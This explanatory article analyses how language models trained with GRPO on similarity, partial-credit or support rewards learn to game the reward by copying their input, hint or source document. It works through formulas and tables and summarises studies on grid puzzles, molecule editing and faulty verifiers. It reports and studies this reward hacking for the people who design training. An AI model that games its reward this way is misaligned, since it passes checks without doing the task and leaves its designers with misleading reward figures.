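# How language models trained by reinforcement learning exploit similarity and partial-credit rewards by copying their inputs

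## Proxy rewards and how a language model is trained on them

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a task, a program or another model scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may measure how closely an answer resembles a target text, how much of the answer is correct, or how well a supplied document supports it. In each case, the model can often score well by copying material supplied with the task. Researchers have seen this in grid puzzles, molecule editing, question answering over documents, and code for graphics processors.

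In reinforcement learning, a language model is called a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The model builds an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is typically zero until the output is complete, when one number scores the whole output. Sampling an output means drawing tokens according to their probabilities until an end marker is drawn, so the same prompt can give different outputs. Training needs that variation because it works by comparing outputs.

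A reward function is any procedure that turns a prompt and an output into a number. It can be a model fitted to human preferences, a rule such as a set of unit tests, or a language model acting as judge. The designers' goal, such as a working program or a true answer, is usually harder to compute than any of these, so they train on a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for the goal. Yang and colleagues retell the classic case of a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded the agent for collecting items as well as for winning, and the boat circled a small area collecting the same items without finishing the race.

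Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving the intended goal, or while harming it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, across all stochastic policies, this holds for two reward functions only if one of them is constant, giving every behavior the same score. A designer therefore can't pick an informative similarity measure that is safe against every policy, and has to consider what a particular model is likely to do when trained on it.

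*Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a threshold. It defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. Optimizing the proxy counts as hacking when the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. If the base policy is the model before training, a model that could never do the task and now just returns its input has lost no true reward, so its copying would count as hacking under the looser definition but not under this one.

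### One GRPO update

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) dominate current training. PPO needs a second network to predict the expected reward, which serves as a baseline for distinguishing good results from ordinary ones. GRPO does not use this network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO samples many outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the others.

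An update begins with the current policy writing G outputs to one prompt. G is often 4, 8 or 16, sometimes far more. The reward function scores them, and the training software converts each reward R into an advantage, the number that says how strongly to make that output more or less likely:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the G rewards in the group. Suppose the task is to write a function that must pass ten tests, and four outputs pass nine, six, six and three of them. The table gives each output's advantage under two reward functions. The first equals the share of tests passed, and the second equals 1 only if all ten pass.

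| Tests passed | Reward: share passed | Advantage | Reward: all or nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first reward, GRPO makes the best of the four bad outputs more likely, even though it still fails a test. This happens because the advantage measures only how an output's reward compares with the others in its group. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences, so rewards of 0.63, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.57 would have given the same advantages. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the learning signal comes entirely from the contrast between samples, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

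Next, for every token in every output, the software computes the small change to the model's weights that would raise that token's probability. It applies the change in proportion to the advantage, reversing it when the advantage is negative. All tokens in an output share one advantage, so if an answer has forty good lines and one bad one, the update pushes the probability of all of them in the same direction.

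A clipping rule keeps the training steps small. Training maximizes the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, A is the token's advantage, and "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has grown by the fraction ε, commonly around 0.2.

Finally, the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy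 puts more probability on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, a coefficient set by hand. GRPO subtracts the penalty in the training objective rather than from the reward, so it doesn't change the advantages.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, set the penalty weight β to 0.1 to keep their model from drifting into degenerate text that exploits the score. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses the same advantage formula but omits the penalty, so a model described as "trained with GRPO" may or may not have been trained with one. Whether the penalty does much to prevent copying is a separate question.

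### Why designers reward resemblance and partial success

All-or-nothing scoring has clear advantages where a good test exists, but the right-hand side of the table shows its weakness. When every sample in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term still acts in this case, and that term pulls the model back toward where it started. A group in which every sample succeeds is equally uninformative, though the model has less left to learn there.

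If the policy solves a given prompt with probability p, the chance that all G samples are correct or all are incorrect is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bansal and colleagues calculate that this chance is 43% for a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and G = 8. Nearly half of the groups for such a prompt therefore provide no training signal, although hard prompts are where the model most needs to improve.

In real training, far fewer groups may provide a training signal than the average success rate suggests, because prompts differ in difficulty. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model on school math problems, with a group of four answers per problem. Of the 800 groups they logged in one run, 54.75% had all four answers wrong and 14.5% had all four right, so only the remaining 30.75% provided any signal. After 200 training steps, accuracy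 on the test problems averaged 28.4%, up from 25.5% before training.

In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions from stored notes on long conversations. Their single graphics card had room for only four samples per question. Rewarding exact matches with the reference answer produced no gradient, because open-ended answers almost never match word for word. They switched to F1, a word-overlap score that combines the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. This restored the training signal, but the improvement was modest. Their best model went from 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and from 0.141 to 0.155 on the other.

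Overlap scores of this kind are similarity rewards, which increase the more the output resembles some text, program, grid or molecule. Partial credit is the broader idea of rewarding an output that is only partly right, for example by the share of tests it passes. GRPO can use either kind of reward to rank four failed outputs.

They aren't the only way to fix the stall, though. When Nie and colleagues doubled the group size to eight, the model reached 81.7% with the same pass/fail reward. When they kept groups of four but dropped the group average, so that every right answer got +1 and every wrong one −1, it reached 73.8%. Much of the stall therefore came from comparing answers only with one another, so a designer who has a reliable check can keep it and change the group size or drop the group average instead.

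A reward that distinguishes between samples more often also does not guarantee a better model. Bansal and colleagues trained a model to rewrite users' questions into search queries. Before training, they checked how often each reward gave different scores to samples in the same group of eight. A pass/fail reward did so in 6.5% of groups, and a graded reward based on the search results did so in 41.4%. Failure was probably not the main cause of the low pass/fail figure, since all eight samples failed in only about 18% of groups. In most of the other groups, all eight presumably succeeded. Yet training on the graded reward barely improved the search. The top three results contained the answer 71.94% of the time, compared with 71.91% for the user's original question. The figure rose to 74% only after the researchers added scores from a rubric based on expert judgments.

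Yang and colleagues observe, however, that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom, and that each extra term meant to guide learning gives the policy something new to exploit. Some training recipes try to combine the benefits of dense and sparse rewards. One they describe, DELTA-Code, starts by rewarding each test passed and later rewards only fully correct programs.

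All of this assumes that a test exists. Often there is none, or running it takes too many resources, and changing the group size or the advantage formula doesn't help. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model at Meta to fix reported faults in real software. Setting up and running thousands of real code repositories was impractical, so they compared texts. A badly formatted answer received a reward of −1. Any other answer received a score between 0 and 1, computed by a standard Python routine, for how similar the model's patch (its list of edits) was to the patch that the developers had accepted. They also tried a reward of 1 for an identical patch and 0 for anything else, but its average was still about zero when training ended, because developers can fix the same fault in many ways. The similarity reward produced better repairs. Wei and colleagues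 acknowledge that it still gives a low score to a patch that works equally well but reads differently, which may discourage the model from exploring such solutions.

### Where similarity rewards are still in use

Programs can be run, so a reward for code doesn't have to rely on similarity. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that rewards from running the code dominate. Similarity rewards are still used where running the code is impossible, resource-intensive or uninformative. One example is code completion, because the target is often a fragment that can't run by itself. Another is writing descriptions of code, where there is no behavior to test and the usual reward is BLEU, a count of word sequences shared with a reference description. Wei and colleagues' patches are a third example.

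Vulnerability repair is the clearest case. A program with a security hole may well pass all its ordinary tests, so passing them after an edit proves little. Two systems in the survey, PairCode and SecRepair, base their rewards entirely on similarity to a reference patch. They combine CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares the structure of the code, with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. The survey is less clear about two newer systems, Vul-R2 and SecCoderX. Its text describes their rewards as learned verifiers that replace reference matching, but its overview of papers also lists them under similarity.

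Masud and colleagues accept similarity as a reward for such tasks but warn that textual overlap doesn't guarantee correct or secure code. They advise making execution the main reward wherever it is available and never treating a similarity score as evidence of correctness. They are also wary of the common practice of combining scores in a weighted sum, because a high similarity score can then make up for a failed test. They prefer to count the secondary score only after the program has passed, but this safeguard can't be used when there is no test.

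Suppose a user asks a model to fix a two-hundred-line program with one wrong comparison in it, and the reward measures how much of the whole returned program matches a developer's corrected version. (Wei and colleagues instead compare patches, and an unchanged program contains no edits to match.) If the model returns the program unchanged, the bug remains, but the score is high because every line but one matches the developer's version. The smaller the fix needed, the higher this score. Rewarding the share of tests passed would have much the same result if the faulty program already passed most of them. An output that rewrites the faulty function in a different style may well remove the bug but score lower, because fewer of its lines match the developer's.

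## What a copied input earns and how training settles on it

The copy score is the reward a model gets for returning its input unchanged. A designer can compute it with a few lines of code before training starts. The score depends on what the reward function compares the output with.

Many reward functions measure similarity to a target, such as the corrected program or the solved grid. A model that copies its input then gets a score equal to the input's similarity to the target. This score depends on how much of the input has to change, so it can vary widely between prompts in the same training set.

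Other reward functions measure similarity to the input itself. Designers use them when an edit should leave most of the original intact, such as when a rewritten paragraph should keep its meaning or a modified molecule should stay close to the one the chemist started from. A copy gets the maximum similarity score on every prompt, so designers also need to score the desired change. The total reward a copy receives then depends on how they weight the two scores.

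Support rewards measure whether a supplied document supports the statements in an answer. A sentence copied from the document is supported by it almost by definition, so copying earns nearly the maximum reward. Copying loses a little reward when the checker makes a mistake or the sentence makes no sense out of context. Paraphrasing adds the risk of losing reward for imprecise wording.

### Computing the copy score

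The routine that Wei and colleagues used to compare patches is SequenceMatcher, from Python's *difflib* library. It finds the longest unbroken stretch that two sequences have in common, then repeats the search in whatever lies to the left and right of that stretch. The similarity ratio is

2M / T

where M is the number of matching elements and T is the total number of elements in both sequences. The elements can be whole lines or single characters. Identical sequences have a ratio of 1, and sequences with nothing in common have a ratio of 0.

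If a fix changes one line of a 50-line program, the faulty and corrected versions have 100 lines between them and 49 lines match, so a copy of the faulty program scores 2 × 49 / 100 = 0.98. Comparing characters instead of lines raises the score further. If the program has 1,500 characters and the fix replaces one of them, a copy scores 2 × 1,499 / 3,000, or more than 0.999.

Even a single statement can have a high copy score. The library's documentation compares "private Thread currentThread;" with the same statement with the word "volatile" added. All 29 characters of the shorter version match, and the two versions total 67 characters, so the ratio is 2 × 29 / 67, or about 0.87. In Java, leaving out "volatile" can cause a fault, because one part of the program may miss a change that another part has made.

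Computing the copy score with exactly the same code as the training reward avoids two possible mismatches. First, the ratio can depend on the order of the arguments. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, while the reverse order gives 0.5. Second, for sequences of 200 elements or more, the routine ignores very common elements by default. Most letters in a long program are that common, so a character-level ratio can be lower than a count by hand.

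Grid puzzles usually use a simpler measure, per-cell accuracy, which is the fraction of cells that match the target. In a 100-cell grid where 8 cells must change, a copy of the input scores 0.92.

For molecules, the standard measure is Tanimoto similarity. Software lists the structural features of each molecule, and the score is the number of features that both molecules have divided by the number that at least one of them has:

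|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the starting molecule and the target each have 40 features and share 36, their union contains 44 features and a copy scores 36/44, or 0.82. The 2M/T formula would give 0.90 for the same overlap. Tanimoto similarity therefore gives copies lower scores, but it still ranks a copy above any molecule with the same number of features that shares fewer of them with the target.

Setting low scores to zero can improve results, but it doesn't remove the reward for copying. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested a code-repair reward based on the textual similarity of patches, and repairs improved when every score below 0.5 became zero, because low scores had given unreliable guidance. Applied to whole programs, the same rule would remove the reward from bold rewrites that failed, but the copy would still earn 0.98.

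### When attempting the task pays

Let c be the copy score, f the average score of a failed attempt, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds completely and scores 1. On average an attempt earns p + (1 − p)f, which exceeds c only if

p > (c − f) / (1 − f)

In the grid example, c is 0.92. Suppose that failed attempts average 0.70 because they also get some of the unchanged cells wrong. The required success rate is then 0.22 / 0.30, or about 73%. A model that solves 60% of such grids would raise its average reward by copying all of them instead.

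The threshold depends heavily on how much has to change. The following table keeps the average failed attempt at 0.70.

| Cells that must change, out of 100 | Copy score | Success rate at which attempting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | above 93% |
| 8 | 0.92 | above 73% |
| 20 | 0.80 | above 33% |
| 30 | 0.70 | above 0% |

This calculation assumes that an attempt rewrites the whole grid, but a model could instead start from a copy and change only a few cells. If it corrects three of the eight wrong cells, it scores 0.95 and beats the copy, so partial credit does let a model move from copying to solving through small improvements. But the model has to find the cells that need changing. An edit raises the expected score only if the new value is more likely to be right than the old one. Since 92 of the 100 old values are right, a model that can't yet tell where the errors are loses reward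 with almost every edit.

A bonus for full success also lowers the success rate a model needs before attempting the task earns more than copying, which supports the advice of Masud and colleagues to keep test results as the main reward. If a solved grid earned an extra point, the required rate would fall to 0.22 / 1.30, or about 17%. A model that solves one grid in ten would still earn more by copying.

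### How a group of samples settles on copying

GRPO compares the few outputs it has sampled rather than computing these averages, so whether it reinforces or discourages copying depends on the other outputs in the group. The table shows the advantages in groups of four for the grid example.

| Group | Failed attempt (0.70) | Copy (0.92) | Success (1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures, 1 copy | −0.58 | +1.73 | |
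| 2 failures, 1 copy, 1 success | −0.98 | +0.68 | +1.28 |
| 1 failure, 3 copies | −1.73 | +0.58 | |
| 3 copies, 1 success | | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 4 copies | | 0 | |

Early in training on a hard task, most groups contain failures and perhaps one copy. The copy gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A copy that scored 0.71 would get the same +1.73, because GRPO removes the scale of the reward differences within a group. Even when another output solves the puzzle, the update makes the copy more likely, along with the solution.

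As copies become more common, a failed attempt receives a larger penalty. One failure among three copies gets −1.73, three times the penalty for a failure among other failures. This discourages the model from attempting the task, even when an attempt might have succeeded.

Once all the outputs in a group are copies, their rewards are identical and give the policy no signal to stop copying. A KL penalty, if there is one, doesn't favor successful attempts over failed ones.

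The policy can still escape copying, because a success among copies gets the full +1.73, but such successes may be rare. Suppose the policy copies 99% of the time, one in five of its other outputs succeeds, and each group has eight outputs. About 92% of groups then contain only copies, about 6% contain a failed attempt, and only 1.6% contain a success. Most of the groups that still change the policy therefore make it even less likely to attempt the task.

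Under a target-similarity reward, a correct answer scores 1, which is more than a copied input earns. A perfect optimizer could find that better output. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) restates a known formula for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of weight β. Each output ends up with its original probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

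Suppose the original model copies 30% of the time, succeeds 5% of the time and fails with a score of 0.70 the rest of the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy copies 62% of the time and succeeds 23% of the time. With β = 0.02, it succeeds 90% of the time. The formula describes an optimizer that accounts for every possible output, while GRPO learns only from what it samples. So when correct answers are rare, copying can take over long before the difference between 0.92 and 1 has any effect.

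If the reward measured only similarity to the input or support by a document, no other output would score noticeably higher than a copy.

### What controlled experiments found

Several 2026 studies examined this process in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on scores from an automatic checker, or verifier. The verifiers in these studies return only 0 or 1 and accept some wrong outputs. This is not quite the same as copying a grid, because an accepted wrong answer earns as much as a correct one, while a copied grid earns slightly less. But the difference has no effect in a group with no correct answer, where rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same advantages as 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.92.

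Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. They conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, and that the damage depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. Random errors do little harm. In one study they cite, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the math questions still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Copying, by contrast, is very easy for the policy to find and reproduce, because the text that earns the reward is already in the prompt. However, their evidence comes from a narrow set of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family.

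Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract long decimal numbers, sampling four answers per problem. Without the added errors, both models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct.

In one version, the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, which is a crude form of partial credit. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models produced. Nearly all the rewards in each group were then equal, and the models stopped improving well below the level they had reached with the perfect checker. This is a measured example of the zero-variance trap, although the models had settled on near misses rather than copies.

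In other versions, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy under the perfect checker was 85.6%. Accuracy stopped at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". Egashira and colleagues looked at the outputs to see why. The model put "Certainly" in front of its usual working, but when the word was "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the program's output.

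They then tested many three-token phrases as triggers and found that two quantities predicted the result well. One was how often the model used the phrase before training. The other was what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the phrase would get from a perfect checker. Phrases that were common at the start and appeared with wrong answers led to collapse, while rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers tended to disappear. A copy is always wrong when the input has to change, so this pattern suggests that copying should be most dangerous in models that already do it often. But the pattern probably depends on the model producing some correct answers that training can reinforce instead. These models solved a fifth of the problems from the start, and if a model solves none, training has nothing better than copies to reinforce.

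### Copying a hint, and the starting mix

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to copying. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing digits, six digits to replace, and a hint. The correct answer had twelve digits. The hint's last two digits were right, but an earlier part was wrong. The checker tested only the last two digits, so copying the hint passed.

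The researchers first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a mixture of correct solutions (30%), copied hints (30%) and answers the checker would reject (40%). They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, using two prompts per round and eight outputs per prompt, or 320 outputs per run. Afterwards, the model almost always copied the hint. On new problems, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Wrong answers made up 56.2% of the accepted outputs before GRPO and 97.8% afterwards. All five repetitions moved in the same direction.

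Moya and colleagues repeated the experiment with a starting mixture of 40% correct solutions, 40% copied hints and 20% rejected answers. Acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8%, and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Although both mixtures had equal shares of correct solutions and copied hints, both models began GRPO producing more accepted wrong answers than correct ones. They point out that changing the mixture also changes what the model has learned in other ways, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the starting shares.

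Since a copied hint and a correct answer earned the same reward, some other force must have favored the hint. Their analysis identifies it. Let g, h and n be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs more likely, and let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In an idealized version of training with exact gradients and tiny steps, q grows whenever

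(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows with q. Each update moves the weights toward a blend of g and h, and the more copies there are among the accepted outputs, the closer the blend is to h. Copying can therefore lead to more copying. The first term is positive when the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favor copies over correct answers, and negative when they do the opposite.

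To test the effect of the starting share of wrong answers among accepted responses, the researchers used a much simpler policy that chooses among 48 fixed responses to each of eight prompts. The checker initially accepted two-thirds of its choices. When the starting share was 10%, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The features of the rejected responses also affected the outcome. When the researchers kept the starting share at 30% and changed only those features, correctness fell early, late or not at all.

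Moya and colleagues also prove that if the only information about correctness comes from the checker, no one can tell from the training record whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong. The prompts, outputs, rewards and weights are the same in both cases. Copying is easier to detect than the cases this theorem covers, because a designer who knows that the input needs changing also knows that an unchanged copy is wrong.

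Outside information about correctness can reverse this outcome. The researchers audited some accepted outputs and adjusted each update to make the audited wrong answers less likely, while trying not to change the overall acceptance rate. From the same starting point, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted output and 95.2% when they audited a quarter, or about 72 per run. A simpler correction that ignored the acceptance rate reached 98.4% with full auditing, but took longer to get there.

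### How prompts affect one another

All prompts share the same model weights, so a habit that training reinforces on one prompt can spread to others. Li and colleagues show that prompts where the checker accepts a wrong answer raise its probability on other prompts too, while prompts where the checker rejects it have the opposite effect. In their simplified analysis, the answer's probability rises when the share of it that falls on accepting prompts exceeds the model's current pass rate. This share gives more weight to prompts whose updates carry over more strongly. Because the pass rate rises during training, the same wrong answer can become more likely early on and less likely later.

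They tested this on a network with about 100,000 weights, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each of 64 single-digit multiplication problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing the number of errors in the checker.

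Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the accepted probability was on wrong answers. After GRPO with groups of eight, that share fell by 10 percentage points when every problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 points when all the problems had the same one. The share rose instead of falling once about 27% of the problems shared a wrong answer. Other training methods moved this threshold, and with some learning rates even isolated wrong answers gained. But at every learning rate where training stayed stable, widely shared wrong answers did better than isolated ones. This difference disappeared when each problem had its own separate network.

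Even with separate networks, when two answers earn the same reward, the gap in probability between them tends to grow in favor of the one that started out more probable. This may also have favored the copied hints in the experiment by Moya and colleagues.

A KL penalty kept the policy close to its original mix of right and wrong answers, which didn't always help. When every problem had its own wrong answer, ordinary training removed most of the wrong answers and reached 97.8% accuracy. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the share of wrong answers didn't change, and accuracy was 82.1%.

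When every task in a training set needs only a small edit, returning the input scores well on nearly every prompt, so it resembles the wrong answer shared by all 64 problems in Li and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is only suggestive, because that answer was always the same two digits, whereas a copied input is a different text each time. The prompts share the procedure of copying, and Li and colleagues did not test whether a shared procedure spreads in the same way as a shared answer. If it does, adding tasks where copying scores poorly would discourage copying on the other tasks too.

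The number of errors in a checker is therefore a poor guide to which ones to fix first. In a final experiment, Li and colleagues began with a checker that accepted both a shared wrong answer and an isolated one on each problem, then compared two repairs that each removed 64 errors. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the isolated ones led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the average gap was 38 percentage points. The checker's reward stayed above 97% in all runs, so a designer monitoring only the reward would not have noticed a problem.

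## Returning the input unchanged in puzzles, molecule editing and rewriting

Some researchers have seen a model return its input unchanged during training, while others added a penalty for unchanged outputs before training began. The penalty is evidence that they expected copying, but it doesn't show that the model would have copied without it.

### Grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids filled with digits that stand for colors. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The answer is often the same size as the new grid and has the same digits in many of its cells.

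The blog post *Running ARC through a O1/R1 style RL fine-tuning loop with GRPO* (2025) describes a programmer's attempt in February 2025 to teach language models these puzzles with GRPO. The first runs used BARC, a large set of puzzles generated by language models. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, solved about 3% of them before training and 27.9% of 100 held-out puzzles afterwards. Its reasoning shrank to a stock sentence or two about replacing one number with another. A second model, which had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek's R1, did worse on the same puzzles, scoring 11.8% after 100 steps. It stopped reasoning and guessed a single digit.

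The programmer suspected that BARC contained too many trivial puzzles and went back to Qwen2.5-7B, training it on REARC, which provides new examples of 400 original ARC puzzles. The model solved about 1% of these before training. Soon after training began, it wrote "..." in place of reasoning and answered with one digit, even when the target was a grid of 24 cells. The run lasted about an hour, during which the reward never rose above 0.1 and accuracy stayed near 1%.

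Any answer in the right format earned a reward of 0.1, whatever its size, and a single digit counted as a one-cell grid. A complete but wrong grid earned the same reward. The single digit was probably just safer, because a one-digit answer has almost no formatting to get wrong.

The programmer then changed the reward so that a correct grid earned 1, a wrong grid of the right size earned 0.1, and any other answer in the right format earned 0.01. After about 20 steps the model had again stopped reasoning. It now produced proper grids, but according to the log, the answer was "often just the test input grid".

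This reward gave 0.1 to any wrong grid of the right size, including a copy of the input. It did not compare cells, as per-cell accuracy does, which would give the copy 0.92 in the earlier 100-cell example. Copying reliably got the size right without solving the puzzle, at least in puzzles where the size doesn't change. GRPO reinforces a copy if the other answers in its group have the wrong size. A correct answer would have earned ten times as much, but with a 1% success rate and eight answers per puzzle, only about 8% of groups would contain one.

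In the last run, the programmer kept the new reward but replaced GRPO with PPO. Answers shortened from about 600 tokens to 400 but still contained some reasoning. In the only example shown in the log, the model proposed leaving every cell unchanged except the four corners. The programmer ran this version only once and acknowledged that the difference could be luck.

All of this comes from one programmer's informal log of short runs. The programmer did not measure how often the model copied, so "often" is an impression from reading the outputs.

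In a second log, *Iteration 24. Using RL to improve BARC induction model*, Guillermo Barbadillo (2025) worried about copying-like shortcuts but did not report observing any. Barbadillo trained a model to write programs that solve ARC puzzles, and suspected that rewarding the share of correct cells would trap the model in a local optimum, so used that share only to break ties. A program that ran and produced valid grids earned 1 point, plus up to 8 for the share of grids it got completely right and up to 1 for the share of correct cells.

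In the 100-cell example, a program that returned its input would earn 1.92 out of 10. If failed attempts get 70% of cells right on average, attempting the puzzle earns more than copying once the success rate passes about 3%. If cell accuracy were the whole reward, that threshold would be 73%. Training raised the share of evaluation puzzles solved within 480 tries from 22.25% to 27%. Some of Barbadillo's runs did collapse, but the model repeated phrases endlessly instead of copying its input.

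### Molecules that barely change

Chemists often start from a useful molecule and look for a variant with one property improved, such as how readily it dissolves in fat. The variant should stay similar to the original so that it keeps the behavior they value. A reward for this task therefore scores both the property and the similarity to the starting molecule, and an unchanged molecule gets full marks for similarity. It also earns credit for the property if the reward gives credit for a value equal to the original's.

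Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Guided Policy Optimization for Molecular Optimization via LLM Reasoning*, used a reward that gives ties full marks:

R = S + I

S is the Tanimoto similarity between the proposed molecule and the starting one. I is 1 if the property is at least as good as before and 0 if it is worse. The unchanged molecule therefore gets 1 + 1 = 2, the maximum, while an edit that improves the property but lowers the similarity to 0.75 gets only 1.75. A copy scores higher than almost any successful edit, whereas in grid puzzles a correct solution still scores higher than a copy.

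The table compares results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, before and after training with GRPO in groups of four responses. Success is the share of test molecules for which the model made the requested change.

| Requested change | Success before | Success after GRPO | Similarity before | Similarity after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a chemical group | 8.6% | 0.5% | 0.76 | 0.99 |
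| Remove a group | 10.7% | 0.8% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Substitute a group | 5.7% | 5.3% | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Change drug-likeness | 18.8% | 13.8% | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Change fat solubility | 26.8% | 37.9% | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Change molar refractivity (related to size) | 25.2% | 21.4% | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Similarity rose on all six tasks, but success fell on five of them. Success initially rose on the sixth, fat solubility, but when training was repeated with different random seeds, it averaged 17.9%, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points, compared with 26.9% for the untrained model. In 100 answers sampled per request on this task, the GRPO model produced about 6 different valid molecules, while a model trained to imitate reference answers produced 64.

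Li, Zhou and colleagues describe the outputs as near-identity edits and give no count of exact copies. But an average similarity of 0.99 leaves little room for adding or removing a chemical group. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model also showed higher similarity and lower success on the three property tasks after GRPO.

The paper attributes the small edits to sparse rewards and poor exploration. Large edits rarely work early in training, so GRPO mostly reinforces tiny ones. The treatment of ties may be a more direct cause, because a policy that never edits already gets the maximum reward.

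One experiment in the paper replaced I with the size of the improvement, so that an unchanged molecule earned nothing for the property. Results stayed about the same on two tasks and got worse on the third. However, the experiment used RePO, the paper's improved method, so it doesn't show whether the change would have fixed plain GRPO.

RePO adds a second training signal. After the model has written its reasoning, the software raises the probability of a known improved molecule as the answer. This pushes the model toward an edit even when every sampled answer is a copy. The success rate for adding a group reached 30.7%, with an average similarity of 0.78. However, the method needs a reference molecule for every training example.

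Rewarding similarity can also help when a model initially changes its input too much. On a second benchmark, which requires several improvements at once, the untrained model's average similarity on one task was only 0.15. GRPO raised similarity to 0.76 and the success rate from 5.2% to 15.6%.

Models can also learn to copy molecules without reinforcement learning. *PairIT* (Lawrence, Vani and colleagues, 2026) tested HierG2G, an older system that learns from pairs of similar molecules to turn the worse one into the better one. All of its outputs duplicated the starting molecule when the goal was a molecule that could cross the blood–brain barrier, and most did when the goal was activity against HIV. The training pairs differed only by small local changes, so a model trained to imitate the targets could get most of each one right by copying the input.

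### Penalties for unchanged molecules

Recent molecule-editing systems are often designed from the start to discourage copying. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MolMem*, trained a model to improve a molecule over as many as five turns, with a reward after each. An invalid molecule gets −0.5 and an unchanged one −0.3. The same molecule can be spelled several ways in text, so the software converts the model's input and output to a standard spelling before comparing them. Otherwise the model could avoid the penalty by respelling its input.

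If similarity to the original molecule falls below 0.4, the reward is −2 times the shortfall. Above 0.4, extra similarity earns nothing, and the reward is five times the change in the property if it improves, but only the change itself if it worsens. Wang and colleagues chose this asymmetry to keep the model from becoming too conservative. An edit with an even chance of raising or lowering the property by 0.1 earns 0.2 on average, while returning the molecule unchanged earns nothing.

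The trained model reached the target for drug-likeness on 91% of test molecules, with an average similarity of 0.47, slightly above the minimum. This is much lower than the 0.99 in the previous experiment, but the tasks and training differ too much to attribute the difference to the copy penalty. Wang and colleagues removed the system's memory, its multi-turn editing and each of its training stages in turn, and the success rate fell each time. They did not test removing the copy penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

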